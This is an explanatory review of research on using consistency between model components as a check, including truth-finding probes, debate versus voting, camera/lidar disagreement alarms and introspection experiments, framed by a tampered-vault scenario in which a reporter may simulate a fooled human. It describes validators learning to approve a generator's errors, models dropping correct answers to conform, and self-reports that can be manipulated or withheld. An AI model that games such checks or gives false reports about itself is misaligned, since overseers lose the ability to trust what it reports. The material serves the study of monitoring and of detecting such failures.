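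The filter requires a model that is already reasonably good. The same training raised the smaller Alpaca-7B's consistency on rewriting sentences in a given style from 61 to 82 percent, but the quality of the rewritten sentences fell slightly. Li and colleagues suspect that the pairs that passed the filter still contained too many errors.

On one of the six tasks, consistency kept rising while accuracy fell. In this task, "plan arithmetic", the model is given an equation such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 and has to change one number on the left so that the result is 52. Consistency rose from 71 to 97 percent over three rounds. The generator's accuracy rose from 44 to 63 percent in the first round but fell to 47.5 percent by the end of the third.

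A rough calculation suggests that the validator learned to approve the generator's mistakes. The calculation assumes that half of the requests are for a correct change, and that the model always succeeds when asked for an incorrect one. An accurate validator would then conflict with the generator on about 28 percent of requests before training and 18 percent after the first round, close to the measured rates of 29 and 18 percent. After the third round, an accurate validator would have conflicted on 26 percent, but the measured rate was only 3 percent. The validator's separately measured accuracy stayed at about 96 percent, which is possible if that test contained few of the generator's mistakes. Li and colleagues did not make this calculation, and it also assumes that the accuracy and consistency scores describe the same kind of answers. If the calculation is right, the validator became nearly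 useless as a check on this task after two or three rounds.

A more recent method avoids the problem by checking the answers. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about images, using pairs of images that differ in a way that should not affect the answer. The model gets a bonus for consistency only if both answers are correct, so matching wrong answers gain nothing. According to the paper, this condition is what makes the consistency signal valid. The method works where a program can verify the answers, which excludes the most important nights in the vault.

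### A statement and its negation

Researchers have also used consistency to look for what a model represents as true, without using its written answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe on a language model's activations. The same probe produces one output for a statement and another for its negation, and the two outputs have to be consistent.

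For the question "Are cats mammals?", the method first builds two texts, one that ends with "Yes" and one that ends with "No". The language model processes both, and the probe converts the activations for each into a probability that the text is true. Call these p⁺ and p⁻. The loss for each question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. With this term alone, a probe that always outputs 0.5 would have zero loss, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. A probe could still reach zero loss by classifying every text that ends in "Yes" as true. To make this harder, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of all "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts.

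Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten sets of questions. CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across five of the models, excluding one that had already trained on most of the questions. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 percent, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent. Swapping "true" and "false" everywhere barely changes the CCS loss, so training doesn't determine which end of a probe's output means "true". The researchers scored each probe in whichever direction was more accurate.

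The most interesting test for the vault used misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before the real one, which lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The probe seemed to find something that did not change when the model's answers got worse. The misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so their results could not test this.

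Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can achieve as low a loss as truth, although Burns and colleagues had argued that few features in a language model other than truth would satisfy these consistency conditions. For any rule h that answers each question with 0 or 1, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters, a probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The probabilities add up to one, and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero. The same useless solutions affect a detector and a reporter.

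A second theorem covers probes that are less than perfectly confident. For any probe, replacing both probabilities with one minus their value on any chosen set of questions reverses its answers to those questions but leaves its loss unchanged. (The proof uses a slightly corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities alike.) The same replacement can therefore turn an accurate probe into one that gives any desired set of answers, with the same loss.

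Both theorems concern probes that could exist. A real probe can only compute simple functions of the activations, and training may not find the bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see which feature training finds. In the first, they added the word "Banana" to a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes were supposed to learn whether each review was positive. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy on that question fell to chance. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting values, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

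A more realistic experiment added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice to each review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review. With a model trained further to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but did not state her view on the case in question. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but remained accurate on other topics.

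Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may not track Alice's beliefs. In the film experiment, for instance, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. They still expect the problem to affect more sophisticated methods. A capable language model has to represent what many different people believe to predict what they write, and each person's beliefs are roughly consistent. Adding more consistency conditions may therefore not separate the model's own knowledge from its representation of someone else's beliefs. Such a representation is a form of the human simulator that a probe can find inside the model.

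The experiments also cast doubt on whether the consistency condition contributes much. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most, did about as well as CCS when applied to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations. The two methods also agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the failures similarly. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, their last word, but the next most prominent difference is not necessarily whether they are true.

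EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, pointed out that principal component analysis does reward consistency indirectly. For two numbers A and B,

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The left side is large when A is high wherever B is low, as the scores of a statement and its negation should be. The similarity between the two methods is therefore weaker evidence against the consistency condition than it appears.

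EleutherAI built on this identity in a project that began in 2023. Its method looks for the direction in the activations that maximises a weighted sum of four quantities:

- how much the scores vary between statements
- how similar the scores of paraphrases of one statement are
- how strongly the scores of statements and their negations oppose each other
- how far apart the scores of labelled true and false statements are

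The best direction has an exact solution, so the result does not depend on random starting values, as it does with CCS.

The test used models fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears. EleutherAI trained the probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder questions with Bob. With the best settings, the probes ranked a random true statement above a random false one about 65 percent of the time, averaged over all layers of the models. A probe that used only the labelled statements did so 63 percent of the time, and one that used only variance and negation did so 61 percent of the time.

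Rewarding opposition between statements and their negations made the results worse, and the best settings left it out. Paraphrases may have helped slightly. The most useful quantity was variance, which measures how prominent a feature is and has no logical connection with truth. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". The benchmark may understate what the method can do, because the method read activations at a point in the text on which the fine-tuned models had not been trained.

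### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger condition. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels from which the model can predict each label when it sees all the others. Its score for a set of labels is

α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label given all the others) − number of contradictions

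The first part, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. Random labels score badly because they don't help predict one another. Labels that follow a concept the model understands score well, but so do labels that are all "true". Counting contradictions rules out labelling everything "true", since two different answers to one maths problem, for instance, can't both be correct.

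The method can't try every possible set of labels, so it searches step by step:

1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the existing ones.
3. If this creates contradictions, change the labels involved to the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.
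5. Return to step 2.

The model then trains on the labels it produced. Wen and colleagues tested this with models from the Llama 3 family and compared it with CCS and with training on correct labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Trained on correct labels | Trained on its own labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Judging answers that may repeat popular misconceptions | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
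| Choosing the better of two chatbot replies | 65.5 (ordinary human labels) | 68.0 | 53.0 |

These results are much better than any CCS achieved on the same tasks, and Wen and colleagues were at first suspicious of them. They repeated the experiment after deleting the correct labels from the files, and one member of the team independently reproduced the findings with different code and a different model. But they could not rule out that Llama's original training data included the benchmark questions.

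Another experiment used a task that models do better than people, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. The method reached 79.7 percent accuracy, compared with 80.5 percent for training on correct labels and 60 percent for human judges, whose labels were perfectly consistent with one another. In a larger trial with Claude 4 Sonnet, an assistant trained with the model's own preference labels did as well on average as one trained with high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. The judge in this comparison was another model from the same developer, so it may share some of the assistant's blind spots.

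The method can only elicit a concept that is already salient to the model, meaning one the model would naturally use for the task. Wen and colleagues tested the method on pairs of poems, defining the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. The model could easily have followed this rule, but nothing in the task indicated that it was the right one, and the resulting labels were no better than chance.

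Removing contradictions from the score made the results only moderately worse on the questions about misconceptions, but on chatbot replies the search then almost always ended with the same label for every pair. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability is the main reason for their success, while the logical checks mostly prevent collapse.

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as the model's own. The model's own labels worked substantially better, and the researchers suspect that these fit the model's understanding of the task more closely. If so, the mistakes in them are not random, and the model is unlikely to average them out the way a learner in co-training averages out random mistakes.

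Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to the objection that many features satisfy the logical conditions. The questions about misconceptions support this to some extent, because "what many people believe" is a plausible alternative to "what is true" there, and the method's labels mostly matched the truth. But people know the answers to those questions and have written about them. In the vault, "the diamond is there" and "a person would think that the diamond is there" are both concepts that a model could apply coherently to every night. Both give labels that predict one another and contain no contradictions, so the method would select whichever set of labels the model can predict more easily.

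## Experiments that compare or exchange outputs at run time

Developers can also leave both components unchanged and, at run time, either compare their outputs or give each component the other's output so that it can revise its own.

### Rules that flag a conflict

A *model assertion* is a short piece of code that reads the inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a score above zero when something looks wrong. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) includes an example from a self-driving car company whose camera and lidar (laser ranging) models sometimes disagreed. One network draws a box around each vehicle in the lidar's 3D data, and another does the same in the camera image. The assertion projects the lidar boxes onto the image and checks that the two sets match. The sample code counts one failure for each lidar box that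 overlaps no camera box, so it would not flag a vehicle that only the camera network finds.

Kang and colleagues checked by hand 50 random cases that this assertion had flagged in a public driving dataset. In 98 percent of them, a model had made an error. For five other assertions, including one for cars that flicker in and out of a video, the figure was between 88 and 100 percent. High figures are expected, because a violated consistency relation implies an error somewhere. However, someone who relies on the lidar would count every flag caused by a camera error as a false alarm, and the figures do not show how many errors went unflagged.

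The assertions found errors that a check on the model's confidence would miss. In street video, they flagged some incorrect boxes even though the network's confidence in them was around the 94th percentile.

Kang and colleagues also used the conflicts for retraining. Wherever the lidar network had found a vehicle, a rule generated a box for the camera image, and the camera network trained on 175 scenes with these boxes. Its mean average precision, a standard score for object detection that runs from 0 to 100, rose from 10.6 to 14.1 without any new human labels. The camera network started out very weak and improved by copying a better one, including any mistakes the lidar network made. On street video, a similar rule that filled in cars missing from single frames raised the score from 34.4 to 49.9. In another experiment, people labelled the flagged frames instead, and the video network reached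 a target score with 40 percent fewer labels than with randomly chosen frames.

### How many errors a comparison misses

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how many objects a camera network and a lidar network each found or missed, which Kang and colleagues could not do. They ran both networks on 187,544 objects that people had already labelled. Both networks found 37.8 percent of the objects, only the lidar network found 22.4 percent, and only the camera network found 8.6 percent. Neither found the remaining 31.2 percent, so comparing their outputs would not flag those objects.

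The camera network therefore missed 53.6 percent of the objects. A comparison would have exposed only 42 percent of these misses and 22 percent of the lidar network's. If the misses had been independent, the two networks would have missed the same objects in about 21 percent of cases, so the real figures imply an error correlation of about 0.4. Distance is part of the reason, since both networks missed 58 percent of objects more than 50 metres away but only 5 percent of those within 10 metres. These figures depend on the choice of networks and cover only missed objects, not false detections. Still, the two networks used different sensors, so they were more independent than a detector and a reporter with the same footage would be.

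For language models, Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how surprising one model's answer is to a second model. The second model doesn't write an answer of its own. It processes the question and the first model's answer, and assigns a probability p to each token (a word or part of a word) of that answer. The score is

exp(−average of log p over the answer's tokens)

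In one example, the first model wrongly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. If the second model gave that one-token answer a probability of 2 percent, the score would be 50. At 80 percent, it would be 1.25.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, a random wrong answer had a higher score than a random right one 73 percent of the time. With the first model's own uncertainty as the score, the figure was 59 percent. On trivia questions, the method did no better than chance for one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy, which Gorbett and Jana attribute to shared gaps in knowledge. Letting the second model write its own answer and comparing the two worked better on school maths problems, at 90 percent against 62, but takes more computation. Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct was barely better than guessing on most tasks.

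*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project in which models translated software. The team first discovered a faulty translation that had passed all checks because a second model, brought in to save money, behaved differently on one piece of code.

### What to do after a disagreement

The system can abstain by blocking the plan. If the two components err independently on 10 percent of nights each, as in the earlier case, the system would block the plan on 18 percent of nights, and the reporter would have been right on half of those. Abstaining does little harm when it keeps a vault shut for a night, but a car on a motorway cannot simply stop.

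The system can instead defer to one component. Always deferring to the same one achieves nothing, because the components give the same answer on all other nights, so the system would just repeat that component's output every night. Deferring helps only if the choice depends on the case. If a rule picks the right component in a fraction q of disagreements, the system's accuracy in this example is

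0.81 + 0.18q

With q at one half, this is 90 percent, the same as for either component alone. With q at 0.6, it is 91.8 percent.

Cao and colleagues extracted such rules from their labelled objects. They recommend trusting the camera for traffic cones and pedestrians with fewer than five lidar points, because only the camera network had found the object in 54 to 67 percent of such cases. They recommend trusting neither network for any object more than 50 metres away with fewer than five points, a rule with a confidence of 91 percent. This second rule covers errors that both networks make, which comparing their outputs cannot do, but the researchers needed labels to discover it.

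A third model can also resolve conflicts between the two components. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a driving system, checks for detected objects with too little support in the lidar data and for lidar clusters that match no detected object. If the same conflict recurs often enough within a short period, the system sends the camera image, with the location marked, to a model that handles images and text, which outputs "keep", "drop" or "uncertain". Waiting for a repeat filters out momentary glitches but delays the decision. In the vault, a third model given the same hacked footage might make the same mistake as the reporter, for the same reason.

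The remaining choice is to ask a person, which becomes expensive when real tampering is rare. Suppose thieves come on one night in 1,000, and the detector catches them but also flags 1 percent of safe nights, giving about ten false alarms for every theft. Blocking every flagged plan is worthwhile if a theft does more than ten times as much harm as a needless block. Human review reduces the harm of each false alarm, provided that the reviewer can find out what happened. A reviewer who only looks at the footage will see a diamond whenever the tampering is perfect, and will wrongly overrule the detector. The reviewer needs another way to check, such as opening the vault, which may be practical on flagged nights even if it isn't every night.

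Gorbett and Jana suggest using their score to withhold answers, pass questions to a stronger model or request human review. They report how well the score ranks answers, but not how many false alarms it causes. A rough estimate is possible if we assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. A ranking accuracy of 73 percent would then mean that catching 80 percent of the wrong answers also flags about half of the right ones. That many false alarms could be acceptable for passing questions to a stronger model, but hardly for requesting human review.

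### A game between two modes of one model

The consensus game lets two outputs influence each other without any further training. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, start from the conflict that Li and colleagues also studied, in which a language model gives an answer but rejects it when asked to judge it. They treat the two modes as players, a generator and a judge, who play the following game for each question:

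1. A coin flip selects "correct" or "incorrect". Only the generator sees the result.
2. The generator picks an answer from a fixed list. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the list might include Honolulu, Chicago and Nairobi.
3. The judge sees only the answer and guesses which way the coin fell.
4. Both players score one point if the guess is right.

The players score well if they agree on which answers are correct, whether or not they are right. If the generator always picks Nairobi for "correct" and Honolulu for "incorrect", and the judge interprets them the same way, they get a perfect score and neither can gain by changing.

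To avoid such useless solutions, Jacob and colleagues penalise each player for moving away from its starting policy, which comes from the language model's probabilities. The generator starts by favouring answers that are more likely when the prompt asks for a correct answer than when it asks for an incorrect one. The judge starts with the probabilities the model gives when asked whether an answer is correct.

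Both players then update their policies 5,000 times. After many rounds, the update rule comes to

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(Q/λ)

The judge's Q is half the average probability that the generator has so far assigned to this answer for the given side of the coin. The generator's Q is calculated the same way from the judge's probabilities. The number λ sets how strongly the method keeps each player close to its starting policy, and was 0.1 in the experiments.

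Suppose the judge starts with a 40 percent probability that Honolulu is correct, and the generator has on average picked Honolulu half the time when given "correct" and a tenth of the time when given "incorrect". The two values of Q are 0.25 and 0.05, so the judge multiplies its weight on "correct" by about 12.2 and its weight on "incorrect" by about 1.65. Its probability that Honolulu is correct rises to about 83 percent. Since Q lies between 0 and 0.5, the game can change the judge's odds by a factor of at most about 150, so an answer that starts out extremely improbable in both modes stays improbable. However, if both modes initially give Nairobi the highest probability, the game will raise that probability further.

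The table gives accuracy in percent for LLaMA-13B, a fairly small model from 2023. ARC contains school science questions, RACE tests reading comprehension, and HHH has 200 questions about which reply is more helpful, honest or harmless. "Generator at the start" is the generator's policy before any exchange.

| Benchmark | Model's usual answer | Generator at the start | Judge at the start | Judge after the game |
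|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| ARC (easy) | 71.2 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ARC (challenge) | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| RACE (high school) | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| HHH | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

On the first four benchmarks, the game beat both starting policies by 2 to 4 points. The improvement over the model's usual answers was much larger on some of them, but most of it came from the starting policy. On the harder ARC questions, for example, 7.4 of the 9.5 points were gained before the players exchanged anything. On HHH, the judge did much better alone, and playing with a weaker generator lowered its score by 8 points. Other values of λ raised the result to 70.6 percent, but an operator without labels would not know which values to choose.

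Jacob and colleagues also compared the game with a majority vote on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Both methods used 20 sampled solutions per problem. The game scored 23.0 percent and the vote 22.5 percent, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

### Models that read each other's answers

In multi-agent debate, the components exchange text instead of probabilities. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues gave the same question to several copies of a model. Each copy wrote an answer, read the others' answers and wrote an updated one, and this could repeat for several rounds. In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy first calculated a total of 225 gems and the other 595. After reading the other copy's solution,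 the first copy changed its answer to 560, and a round later to the correct 595.

With three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds, debate reached 81.8 percent on arithmetic, compared with 67.0 percent for a single copy and 69.0 percent for a majority vote. On GSM8K, debate scored 85 percent, a single copy 77 percent and a majority vote 81 percent. These tests had only 100 questions each, and the 4-point difference between debate and voting on GSM8K is about the size of the reported margin of error. Debate also used more computation than voting, since every copy had to read the others' answers and write a new one.

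Du and colleagues describe cases in which every copy was wrong at first but the copies reached the right answer through debate, which a vote on their initial answers could not have done. In other debates, the copies agreed on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. Prompts that made the copies more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

### Debate against a simple vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether the benefit of debate comes from the exchange or just from having several answers. They ran several forms of debate with five copies of a model on seven benchmarks, and compared the results with a majority vote on the copies' first answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1 percent, the best form of debate 73.8 percent and the vote 76.9 percent. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 percent. Debate had the advantage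 of more compute, since the vote used only the answers given before the exchange. Debate did slightly better than the vote on some benchmarks, such as questions about professional medicine.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent's belief is like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent draws its answer at random from the urn, then adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it reads. Suppose each of five agents starts with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and reads all five answers, including its own. On average, three of the answers are right, so each urn ends up with nine right balls and six wrong ones, which is still 60 percent right. Individual debates drift towards the right answer or away from it, but the expected share stays the same. Such a process is called a *martingale*. Choi and colleagues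 proved that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale if the agents it reads have, on average, the same belief in that answer as it does. In their experiments, the average accuracy of the individual agents was nearly flat from round to round.

A debate like this can be less accurate than a vote. If five agents are each right 60 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, independently of one another, their majority is right about 68 percent of the time. If they first debate until they are unanimous, and each is still right 60 percent of the time, the group is right only 60 percent of the time too.

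The theorem depends on the assumption that agents count answers without weighing the arguments. If agents find sound arguments more persuasive than flawed ones, their beliefs drift towards the truth and the theorem no longer applies. To show how much this could matter, Choi and colleagues tested an idealised version of debate in which agents never change a correct answer. This raised accuracy on logic questions after five rounds from 50 to 68 percent, but it requires knowing the correct answer. A practical version, in which agents sometimes adopt the majority's answer from the previous round, raised the two-round average with Qwen2.5-7B to 76.3 percent, still just below the vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a theorem by Hu and co-authors, which shows that debate can beat the vote under different assumptions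 about how agents learn from one another. Experiments are needed to determine which assumptions better describe real models.

Several studies from 2026 tested debate under equal budgets. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) allowed nine answers per question, either from three agents over three rounds or from nine independent attempts followed by a vote. Across 23 models, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, but had no advantage over the vote. Both methods generated the same number of answers, but debate processed more text because its agents had to reread a growing transcript. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) counted this reading toward debate's budget as well. The vote then matched or beat debate in 93 percent of 980 settings, and debate was significantly better in 0.5 percent. The gap nearly disappeared when the budget was large. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe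 but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found a slight average advantage for debate under a matched budget, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

Debate has also performed worse than a single model working alone. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Qwen scored 66.7 percent on difficult MMLU questions when it repeatedly corrected its own answers and 60.7 percent when it debated. Compute was unequal here too, as debate used nearly three times as many tokens. According to *PACE* (2026), Tran and Kiela found that a single agent matches or beats debate when both use the same number of thinking tokens.

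Debate and other exchanges do sometimes beat a vote. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports a lasting gain over the vote with the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It also finds that debate helps more when the vote more often fails to select a right answer that was among the first proposals. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) found no benefit over a vote with equal compute on six benchmarks where every agent saw the same information, because messages mostly repeated what their readers already had. But when the answer was spread over more documents than any one agent could read, agents that organised themselves did beat the vote. This fits the convergence proofs, in which exchange adds information only if the parties see different things. A detector and a reporter with the same footage are more like the agents in the six benchmarks than those in the document search.

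### Correct answers that models give up

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that accuracy could fall during a debate even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Models often switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after reading the others' reasoning, and tended to agree with flawed arguments instead of challenging them.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that models changed 37 percent of their answers on a harder version of MMLU when asked to reconsider without seeing any other model's answer. Seeing the other models' answers added roughly 7 to 10 percentage points, and seeing their full reasoning added about 4 more. A study that counts every change of answer during a debate as conformity would therefore greatly overstate the effect of the exchange.

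Other models' answers do strongly affect which way a model switches. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models judged cases separately and then again after seeing one another's verdicts. They were unanimous on 39.5 percent of cases at first and on 95.2 percent after a single round of exchange. Excluding ties, 96.3 percent of the changed verdicts moved towards the majority that the judge had just seen. The exchange makes disagreement much less useful as an alarm, because it would have flagged more than half of the cases beforehand and fewer than one in twenty afterwards. A developer who wants both an alarm and an exchange can record each component's first output and compare those outputs before letting the components see each other's answers.

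## Experiments that compare internal detectors with a model's own reports

In some experiments, researchers change a language model's activations while it processes a text, but leave the text as it is. They train a probe to tell changed runs from unchanged ones, and they ask the model whether anything in its computation changed. These experiments are the closest existing test of a detector and a reporter that share an input. The researchers know whether they changed the activations, so if the probe flags a change and the model answers "no", they can tell which one is wrong, which nobody could do in the vault.

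The design also exposes a human simulator. The text is identical in both kinds of run, just as the footage is identical whether the diamond is safe or stolen, so an answer based only on the text cannot do better than chance.

### Changes that a model can name

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models with concept injection. To obtain a pattern for "all caps", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations during a conversation whose prompt explained that researchers might inject "thoughts". In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It said so before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

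Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time with the best choice of layer and strength. A detector like this is useful mainly when it reports an injection. Suppose half of all runs contain an injection and the model never reports one falsely. A "yes" then proves there was an injection, but a "no" only lowers the probability from 50 to about 44 percent. Lindsey also warns that the models may invent the other details they report, such as the thought feeling "overly intense".

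Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a report can depend on an earlier internal state. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into one of the model's answers, where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Because the report depended on the internal state, someone who could alter that state could also make the report false.

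### Changes that a probe finds and the model does not report

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) compares probes with models' own reports in eight smaller open-weight models, which have 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. While a model processed a benchmark question, Ferrara altered its activations at layer 16, then asked the model whether its computation had changed and how sure it was.

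A high rate of correct "yes" answers would prove little, since a model might say "yes" every time. Ferrara therefore paired each altered run with a *sham* run, which has the same benchmark question and the same question about changes but no alteration. Mistral-7B reported a change on 95 percent of the altered runs, which looks impressive until one learns that it also did so on 90 percent of the sham runs. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" on all of both. (Lindsey's experiment included unaltered runs too, and according to Ferrara, Anthropic's production models never claimed an injection in 100 of them.)

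Ferrara scored the answers by how often an altered run got a stronger "yes" than a sham run, counting ties as half. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent. The score was 50.07 percent over 11,216 pairs of runs, which amounts to one or two more "yes" answers in 1,000 altered runs than in 1,000 sham runs. Ferrara calculated that the true advantage over chance is below 0.15 percentage points.

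All of these pairs come from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The other six models contributed at most 88 pairs each to a separate comparison, which also found no advantage overall. Two of the six, the smallest Qwen model and a DeepSeek model, rarely gave an answer that the software could read, so they contributed only 10 and 12 pairs, respectively. The evidence that there is no advantage is therefore very strong for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and much weaker for the other six.

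Ferrara trained probes only for the same two models. Ferrara ran each model on 96 benchmark questions, once with the alteration and once without, which gave 192 sets of activations per model. Each probe learned from 144 of these and classified the other 48. The probe for Qwen2.5-7B got 46 right (95.8 percent), and the probe for Mistral-7B got 36 right (75.0 percent). Guessing would get about 24 right. With so few test cases, the Mistral-7B probe's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 61 to 85 percent. Either result is unlikely to be due to chance, because Ferrara retrained each probe 200 times on shuffled labels and none of those probes did as well.

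Both figures are for layer 16, where Ferrara made the change. Probes at layers 20 and 24 made no errors on the 48 cases, so the information was still present in later layers, closer to where the model forms its answer. Ferrara concludes that the failure lies in the path from the internal state to the verbal report.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, since the probe learned from labelled examples of the change and the model saw none. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 400 altered and 400 sham runs. When tested with new alterations, the copy answered correctly on all 100 altered and all 100 sham runs. Training with labels can therefore build a path from the internal change to the model's report, much as training can make a reporter match any other output, but no such labels are available for the vault.

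As a further control, Ferrara altered the untrained models' activations in random directions. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 38 percent of these runs, compared with 7 percent of the runs with the main alteration and 5 percent of the sham runs. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B also reported random changes more often than the main alteration. Ferrara interprets this as a response to general disturbance. These rates don't come from matched pairs, but they make it risky to conclude that the models cannot report any change to their activations.

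Qwen2.5-7B always answered "no", but its average stated confidence in that answer was 62 percent on altered runs and 86 percent on sham runs. An altered run ranked below a sham run in confidence 65 percent of the time. A consistency check that compares only a flag with a "yes" or "no" would discard this signal. However, this was the strongest result among eight models, and Ferrara did not correct for having looked at all eight.

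### Where the change happens

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap between the probe and the model's own reports in some conditions. OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences while the researchers altered its activations on one of them. The probe and the model each had to identify that sentence, so the model could not succeed by always answering "yes". Random guessing would be correct 11.1 percent of the time.

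OLMo's developers published versions from throughout its training, so Rubin and colleagues could follow how both abilities developed. The table compares their results with Ferrara's. For Ferrara's models, the column for the model's answer shows the share of pairs in which the altered run produced the stronger "yes", with ties counted as half.

| Experiment | Probe | Model's answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
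| Ferrara, Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% | 50.05% | 50% |
| Ferrara, Mistral-7B | 75.0% | 50.1% | 50% |
| Rubin and colleagues, early in training, change at layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Rubin and colleagues, released model, change at layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% | 11.1% |
| Rubin and colleagues, released model, change at layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% | 11.1% |

A probe could find the location long before the model learned to report it, which the model did without any training on the task. But moving the change from layer 0 to layer 6 cut the model's accuracy by more than half. Rubin and colleagues conclude that poor reports at one site don't show a general inability. The good reports at layer 0 don't show a general ability either, because the researchers chose that layer, and a change four times the size of a typical activation, after seeing that these gave the model its best score.

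With the change at layer 6, the probe and the model must have disagreed on at least 45 percent of trials, since their accuracies differ by that much. The model was wrong in most of these cases. Rubin and colleagues saved only total accuracies from this part of the study, so nobody can calculate how often both were wrong on the same trial, which is the figure that matters most for a disagreement alarm.

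A probe can also find the altered sentence in an untrained network, with 37.2 percent accuracy, because the architecture carries a trace of the change to later positions even when the weights are random. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations contain a trace of the change, but not that any other part of the model uses it.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, examined how such a trace reaches the answer. They altered the activations at one of ten positions, or at none, and asked the model to name the altered position or answer "none". In three models, they found two small groups of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. The 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether the model names any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which one.

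Zou and colleagues then replaced the outputs of some heads with those from an unmodified run. When they did this to the gate heads, the models answered "none" more often, even when the router heads still supplied the location. A model can thus contain the information needed for a report and still answer "none", because a separate mechanism blocks the report. This supports Ferrara's explanation in principle, although Zou and colleagues studied different models and a different task.

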